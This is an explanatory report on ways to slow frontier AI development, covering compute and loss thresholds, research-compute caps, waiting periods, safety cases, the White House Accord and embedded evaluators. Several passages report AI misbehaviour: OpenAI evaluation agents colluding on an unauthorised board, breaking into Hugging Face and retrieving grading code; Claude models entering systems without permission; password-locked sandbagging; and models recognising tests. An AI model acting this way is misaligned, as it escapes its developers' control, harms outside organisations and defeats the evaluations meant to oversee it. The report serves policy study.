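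A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs is not a frontier model under California's SB 53, however capable it is. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had already left one serious incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has argued for 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

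The disclosure is also a problem for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 29,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is about a fifth of the number of AI chips that smugglers brought into China in 2024, by the central estimate given earlier. backslashN notes that one proposal, Plan A, would publish better training methods, on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods, and that matching its successors would take more.

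### Limits on pretraining loss

If compute no longer tracks capability well, a limit could instead apply to something developers measure in the model, such as pretraining loss. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

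In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on a model's loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. GPT-4o scored 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. The developers would then agree on the next limit.

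Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it remains informative after models can answer every question in a test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be, so a limit could take effect before the most capable version of a model exists.

There is little time to agree on the first limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. The trend may not be very reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that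 its sample of code is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Companies also measure loss in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they will report losses of 0.90 and 0.72 per token. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, but they would first have to agree on the texts and keep them out of everyone's training data.

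### Three objections to a loss limit

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he thinks it would work badly as a limit, for three reasons.

The first is that loss leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's account of his post.

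| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This happened at OpenAI because it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress solely to training done after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore allow at least a year and a half of rapid progress.

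Kaplan's second reason is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or not correct for an unfamiliar format in the test data. These changes wouldn't necessarily harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in reply to Davidmanheim, who thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives but accepts that a developer could deliberately raise it on a particular dataset.

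The third reason concerns safety. A developer that reached the limit could give a smaller pretrained model much more reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan also reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which might have improved its behaviour.

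There is also a safety argument for limiting loss. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less of it available to monitors. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models. It is unclear who is right. Kaplan's first objection is much stronger, and it is enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki, however, wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

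### Limits on a capability index

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures of finished models: a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) would check the results on unreleased models.

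A limit on the general score would at least count gains from every stage of training, whether they came from more compute, better methods or more reinforcement learning. Lewis's objection that the index has no fixed unit is less serious here, because a limit only requires the index to rank models correctly.

Anthropic's version of the index also shows how hard it would be for outsiders to check such a limit. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores. Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of a model. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only as the public can use them. A common limit would require running the same tests with the same effort on every model.

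Benchmarks also become less useful over time. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scores levelled off at around 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, according to Understanding AI. Someone would have to keep adding harder tests, and each change could move a developer closer to the limit or further from it. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the skills most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test. This is a particular problem for a limit on speed, which most needs to track those skills.

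AI companies normally want high scores, but under a limit they would want low ones, at least for models close to that limit. Kaplan argues that to cheat in this way, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and that auditors could detect a lie more easily than a subtle change in pretraining. This argument is fairly convincing for a model that customers use, but less so for one that stays inside the company, where no customer would notice the difference between its official score and its real ability.

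A developer might be able to hide particular abilities without weakening the whole model. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the user supplied a password, while still performing normally on other tasks. Models might also underperform without the developer's instruction, if they recognise a test and have some reason to score badly. Evaluators can often recover hidden abilities by briefly training the model on good examples, but only if the developer lets them. This need for access is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, whatever index they use.

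Even an honest capability score is available only after a model is finished, when its developer could already be using it for research. Stein-Perlman raises a related objection to capability limits, which is that a company held below the limit keeps finding better training methods and so can advance quickly once the limit rises. The objection also applies to loss limits, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic has raised it. Stein-Perlman would rather restrict the compute available for research, which the next section examines.

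### Compute as a first filter

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training. A developer that knows how many parameters and tokens it plans to use can calculate in a minute whether the run will cross 10^25 operations, months before anyone could test the model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo adds that regulators can track compute fairly easily, and that a compute threshold mainly burdens large companies that can afford to comply. He also warns that these benefits depend on pretraining remaining the main source of new capabilities.

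A compute threshold can miss some models and still be useful if regulators have another way to reach them. The EU, for example, can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has also closed a loophole for smaller copies of large models. When it decides whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, it includes the compute used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

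Legislators could also lower the threshold every year. If California had cut its 10^26 threshold sixfold each year from September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, the threshold would reach 10^25, the number Anthropic now recommends, at about the end of 2026. A year later it would be 1.7 × 10^24, low enough to cover DeepSeek's V3 and many models from much smaller companies. Sacks's concern about their costs would then be stronger. California's revenue test spares small developers the heavier duties, but a small company with a dangerous model would also face only the lighter ones. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

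## Limits on research compute and waiting periods for new models

A cap on individual training runs would leave the rest of a company's research unrestricted. Two newer proposals would restrict that research directly. One would cap the share of compute that a company may spend on making models more capable, and the other would make the company wait before using a new model in its own research. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and these proposals are two of the more specific answers.

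### Auditing how a company uses its compute

The most detailed plan for a cap comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants it to slow down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and then move much of it away from capabilities research.

For the disclosure, the company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip and for how long. Because some chips are much faster than others, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company adds an estimate of its idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet in use, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks.

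In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. After the reallocation, it uses 19% for capabilities research, 51% for serving customers and 11% for other research.

The auditor has to confirm that the company has described the logged jobs accurately and isn't running others on chips outside the log. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

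### Telling safety research from capabilities research

Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Anthropic used a similar rule when it reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Without such a rule, a company under a cap would have an incentive to relabel its research as safety work. But the rule also puts a lot of real safety work under the cap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company would have to fit that work under the same cap as research that only makes models more capable.

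An earlier version, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The publication rule is meant to spare regulators from deciding whether the research is really about safety. A company could use that 25% to make its models more capable, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

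The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company might keep its best methods out of any experiment it had to publish, so the results would reveal less about its real models. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some code, such as any that would reveal a model's architecture, and starts the safety minimum at about 5%. Regulators would raise the minimum only if the work turned out to improve safety without advancing capabilities too much.

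The minimum share of compute reserved for customers matters more for speed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a company divides its chips and finds that extra safety research doesn't delay capabilities at all if the company takes the compute from its customers. Reserving 70% for customers prevents that but creates new loopholes. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Raising the customers' minimum to 100% would amount to a pause, although companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

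### How much a cap would slow research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an equation for the pace of progress:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

Here F is the capability of the best model, φ(F) is how productive research is with a model that capable, x is the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, and K is the company's total compute. The exponent of one half means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In Gan's scenario, φ rises tenfold between a model that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

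Suppose a cap cuts the research share of compute from 50%, Gan's baseline, to 15%. Research compute falls to 0.3 times its previous level. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so at a given capability, progress continues at about 55% of its previous pace.

But the company keeps buying chips. If its total compute doubles every six months, about as fast as OpenAI's has grown, it will grow by a factor of 3.3 in 10.4 months, which is enough to restore research compute to its earlier level. Development will have returned to its old pace by then, or sooner if models have improved in the meantime, because φ will also have risen.

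The cap still has some effect after that, because the company would be going faster without it. But on any given day, the capped company has as much research compute as it would have had 10.4 months earlier without the cap. Under this equation, even a permanent 15% cap therefore can't delay any level of capability by more than 10.4 months while compute keeps doubling at that rate. With Gan's numbers, progress that takes 18 months at full speed takes about 25 months under the cap. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have recently done, the maximum delay would be about 16 months.

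A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would be much stronger than a cap on its share of the total. A cap on the share gives companies an extra reason to buy chips, because 15% of a larger total allows more research. If research compute instead stayed at 15% of the company's total compute when the cap began, the same 18 months of progress would take almost five years. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests an absolute cap of 10% of the level of spending at the end of 2026.

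Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, and the exponent is particularly uncertain. If it were 0.75, the same cap would cut the pace to about 41% of its old level, and if it were 0.25, only to about 74%. The old pace would return on the same date either way, because that date depends only on how fast compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizons. The model assumes that AI cannot rapidly speed up its own development without more compute, which the paper calls contestable.

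### Adding a tax

A regulator could tighten the cap as compute grows. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues for adjustable limits on the grounds that nobody can know in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that ends before then might do no good, and a rebound in progress afterward could even leave less time when it is most needed.

Calero would combine a hard cap on a company's total research compute with a progressive tax on compute below the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model escaping human control, while the tax is meant for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. With invented numbers, a company might pay no tax on its first 10,000 research chips, a tax of half the running cost on the next 10,000,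 and a tax of twice the running cost beyond that, up to a cap of 30,000 chips.

Unlike a cap alone, a tax on research compute gives a company a reason to drop its least promising experiments even when it is within its limit. A government could also change the tax rate in small steps. But companies competing for a lead worth many billions of dollars might just pay the tax, so a government would probably have to rely mainly on the cap. Both would require the same audit, since both give companies a reason to report research compute as something else.

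### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but delays using that model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but includes a speed limit among five principles for legislation. He wants to prevent the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which humans are not involved. His proposed wait would cover models with significantly greater capabilities and last 60 to 90 days at first, though a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

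Anthropic is already trying a shorter waiting period of 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Westover suggests a much longer wait of six months, and the AI Futures Project suggests nine.

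How much a waiting period delays research depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the model would make research 20% faster, researchers spend a 14-day wait doing work that would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they lose a little over two days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven. A waiting period therefore delays research only slightly while AI models contribute modestly to it, and much more if they start to do most of it. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have less reason to object.

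Under a nine-month wait, the public would probably be using a new model well before the company's researchers could. The wait would also delay the point at which a model capable of sabotaging research, or of passing its own goals on to its successor, could do so.

The rule needs a clear definition of a new model. A company that improves its model slightly every week could argue that no single update makes the model significantly more capable. Auditors would also need to see what AI models are doing inside the company and decide whether it counts as research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this requires the same audit of compute as a cap, because a company could run the new model on chips outside the log. A company could also let an outside firm do the research with its new model, or use a competitor's latest model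 for its own research.

### Estimates of the delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. BNN Bloomberg reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with them by then. Amodei said the decision was proactive and not prompted by a security incident.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of this delay and of the waiting periods. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap. They measure the delay to an "intelligence explosion", meaning extremely fast progress through recursive self-improvement.

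| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
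| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When the run starts, it can use any better methods that researchers found during the six weeks. Lifland calls this build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang", and it is one way rebound happens. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay. The estimate also doesn't count the extra time to work on safeguards, which is what Anthropic wanted from the six weeks.

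The cap appears to have a much larger effect than the waiting periods. Gan's equation gives a similar figure for the cap's effect. If the company starts at Larsen and Dean's example of 64% instead of 50%, the longest possible delay from a 15% cap is about 12.6 months.

These numbers are uncertain, and probably too high for any law that a government might really pass. Lifland's figures for the legal waiting period are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that from January 2027 the period applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The forecasting model also treats the growth of compute as fixed and assumes that AI models' research judgement will keep improving quickly. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI models improve more slowly at judging whether a result has real value outside the experiment. This change moved the projected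 date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

The delay is the difference between two runs that share the same assumptions, so an error of 20 months in the date does not mean an equal error in the delay. But the effect of a waiting period depends directly on how much AI models speed up research, and the two versions differ on that. No estimate is fully independent either, because the AI Futures Project favours a slowdown and Gan took several inputs from its work.

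### Using both, and California's SB 27

A cap on research compute works immediately, while a waiting period for new models matters most once AI models do much of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), posted on LessWrong under the usernames elifland and romeo, Lifland and Dean judge a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and think the best policy would use both. They were responding to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who prefers to restrict the internal use of new models.

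SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research. It would also bar those developers from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after the last change to its weights. During that period, they could still test the model, train it further, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. Both rules would apply from 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

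In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they have advised one of its sponsors, but they describe a serious gap. The bill's limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Algorithmic efficiency is growing so fast that a new model below that threshold could probably beat the larger, older models that companies could use after a wait of several months. A company could then do its research with the smaller model and avoid the wait. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies might escape the cap in the same way.

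Enforcement would also start slowly. Independent checks on companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit until then. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, so one with many kinds of chip could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might provide an extra year or so, but they call that "quite" optimistic.

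### Pacing by safety case

Compute caps and waiting periods slow a company down whether or not its next model is dangerous. Under safety-case-based pacing, by contrast, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, development would stop until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. Similarly, Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company from training, releasing or internally using models that pose an unacceptable risk.

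In August the AI Futures Project described a version in which several embedded evaluators would estimate each company's risk for a coming period and the government would set a maximum. Its example allows each of three companies an average risk of about 1% a month. It assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover and that this system could reduce it to about 40%. The project acknowledges that this is "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

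The main argument for limiting risk rather than speed is that it delays development when delay is most useful. A constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time may be more useful later, when progress is riskier and the models themselves can help with safety research. Under a limit on risk, companies also benefit from precautions that would make no difference under a limit on speed. A company could continue development by choosing a less efficient but safer method, such as one that keeps its models' reasoning readable. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it would have to stop using that model, not just build the next one more slowly.

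Westover argues that auditors can't yet do this job because nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loosely grounded judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and approval could make dangerous development look responsible. Their decisions could also favour some companies over others. Westover adds that the danger extends beyond any one model, because thieves could steal a company's methods and use them to build something worse, even if the company never released a dangerous model itself.

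The AI Futures Project had already raised several of these problems in August, when it still called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system. Westover's objection is mostly about what would work now. He wants a cap or a six-month wait as a stopgap while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

No one can estimate how much a safety-case rule would slow progress without knowing how strict the auditors would be. If they approved every model, the rule would cause almost no delay, and if no argument could satisfy them, it would become a pause. One of Westover's lesser worries is that a pause could last too long, giving a rival time to build powerful AI first. A cap on research compute is cruder but more predictable. Auditors can check it by counting chip-hours and classifying jobs, which is difficult but easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

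A cap might also make it easier for companies and countries to coordinate. Competitors have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, once its models become dangerous. If it visibly sacrifices research compute now, they have better evidence that it is serious.

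## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

AI companies could adopt a compute cap or a waiting period without a law requiring it, and Anthropic has taken small steps of this kind with its 14-day waits and a postponed training run. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, while frontier development continues at nearly the same speed.

### The cost of slowing alone

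In a simple game theory model of the problem, two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. The invented numbers below are the value of each outcome to one company, and the other company's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 4, racing while the other slows at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing while the other races at 0. If a company puts the chance that its rival will slow at *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is the better choice only if *p* is more than two thirds. With four rivals, any one of which could spoil the result by racing, the company would have to be about 90% sure that each would slow, assuming they decide independently.

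Game theorists call this an assurance game, and verification could solve it by making each company more confident that the others will slow down. The problem is harder if a company would rather win alone than slow down together. If the score for winning alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which verification would only confirm that the rival had slowed and was now easy to beat. A penalty of more than 2 points would solve it by making slowing the better choice in every case.

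AI executives usually describe their situation as the first game. Their statements are weak evidence that it is, because a company that hoped to win alone would also want its rivals to slow down.

### The 2023 letter and the safety frameworks

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

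No major developer paused. In May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded xAI the same month the letter came out, and xAI released its first model in November. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

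The letter also set no test for when the pause should end. Later that year, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed tying pauses to test results. If a model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same until everyone had adequate safeguards. Companies could do this under public pressure alone, by agreement with one another, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. Without such a law or a binding contract, the scheme would depend on the companies' goodwill.

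A pause might also slow research less than it seems to. Alaga and Schuett would stop developers from publishing related research but are less sure that developers should stop conducting it. They also recommend planning other projects for the idle chips. A company could therefore use the pause to develop better methods for its next model.

Companies adopted a weaker version of the idea, in which each one sets its own thresholds. Anthropic published the first major framework in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

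The companies later loosened some of these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, and Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Both changes are what one would expect from the payoff table, where a company that keeps such a promise alone gets the worst outcome.

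There is no well-documented case of a framework's threshold forcing a company to stop training a model. The known delays are smaller and mostly concern releases. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, and released it in August. The clearest delay to development itself came when Anthropic proactively postponed a pretraining run.

Companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agrees that the risk of catastrophe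 was low. But METR thinks Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's plan

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the companies a much more concrete reason to slow down. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its test from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

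Other companies have had similar, less severe incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Amodei cites the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI models are speeding up the development of their successors. He worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

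His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives them continuous access so that they can check its safety practices and commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

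Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In the assurance game, it is sensible for a company to take this step alone, because it makes later promises easier to believe without slowing the company much. Any substantial slowdown has to wait for the second step.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but the company still needs money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Musk's support is hard to take as a promise of restraint, given what he did after signing the 2023 letter.

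### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
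2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

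None of the four layers limits speed. A company could satisfy all of them and double its research compute the next day. The outside auditor might eventually help with pacing, but only if the companies adopted a limit for the auditor to check.

### What embedded evaluators can establish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

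METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the best indication so far of what such access can achieve. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed the team measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. The team also learned when each model became available to most employees.

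An auditor would need much of this information to check a limit on speed. Figures for compute in each area could help verify a cap on research compute, and the date when staff first got a new model is essential for verifying a waiting period. But METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. With this kind of access, it would be hard to catch a company that left some of its chips out of its records.

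METR found an important difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, which no outsider could have noticed without seeing the private one. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

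Anthropic said it had redacted most of METR's best evidence to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could state where a redaction mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it points to a problem for pacing, because the evidence that would best show how fast a company is advancing might also help its rivals go faster. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by reporting only whether the company had kept within an agreed limit. Rivals would not need to know which methods it used, but they would have to trust the evaluator.

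Karpf doubts that they should. He points out that the government requires banks to accept the on-site supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on much lower pay might hope to join the company they are checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

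METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that it is still independent. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes but cannot make the company slow down, and it depends on Anthropic for access.

### Models held back from release

Evaluators with inside access will matter more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training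 to stop.

The staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

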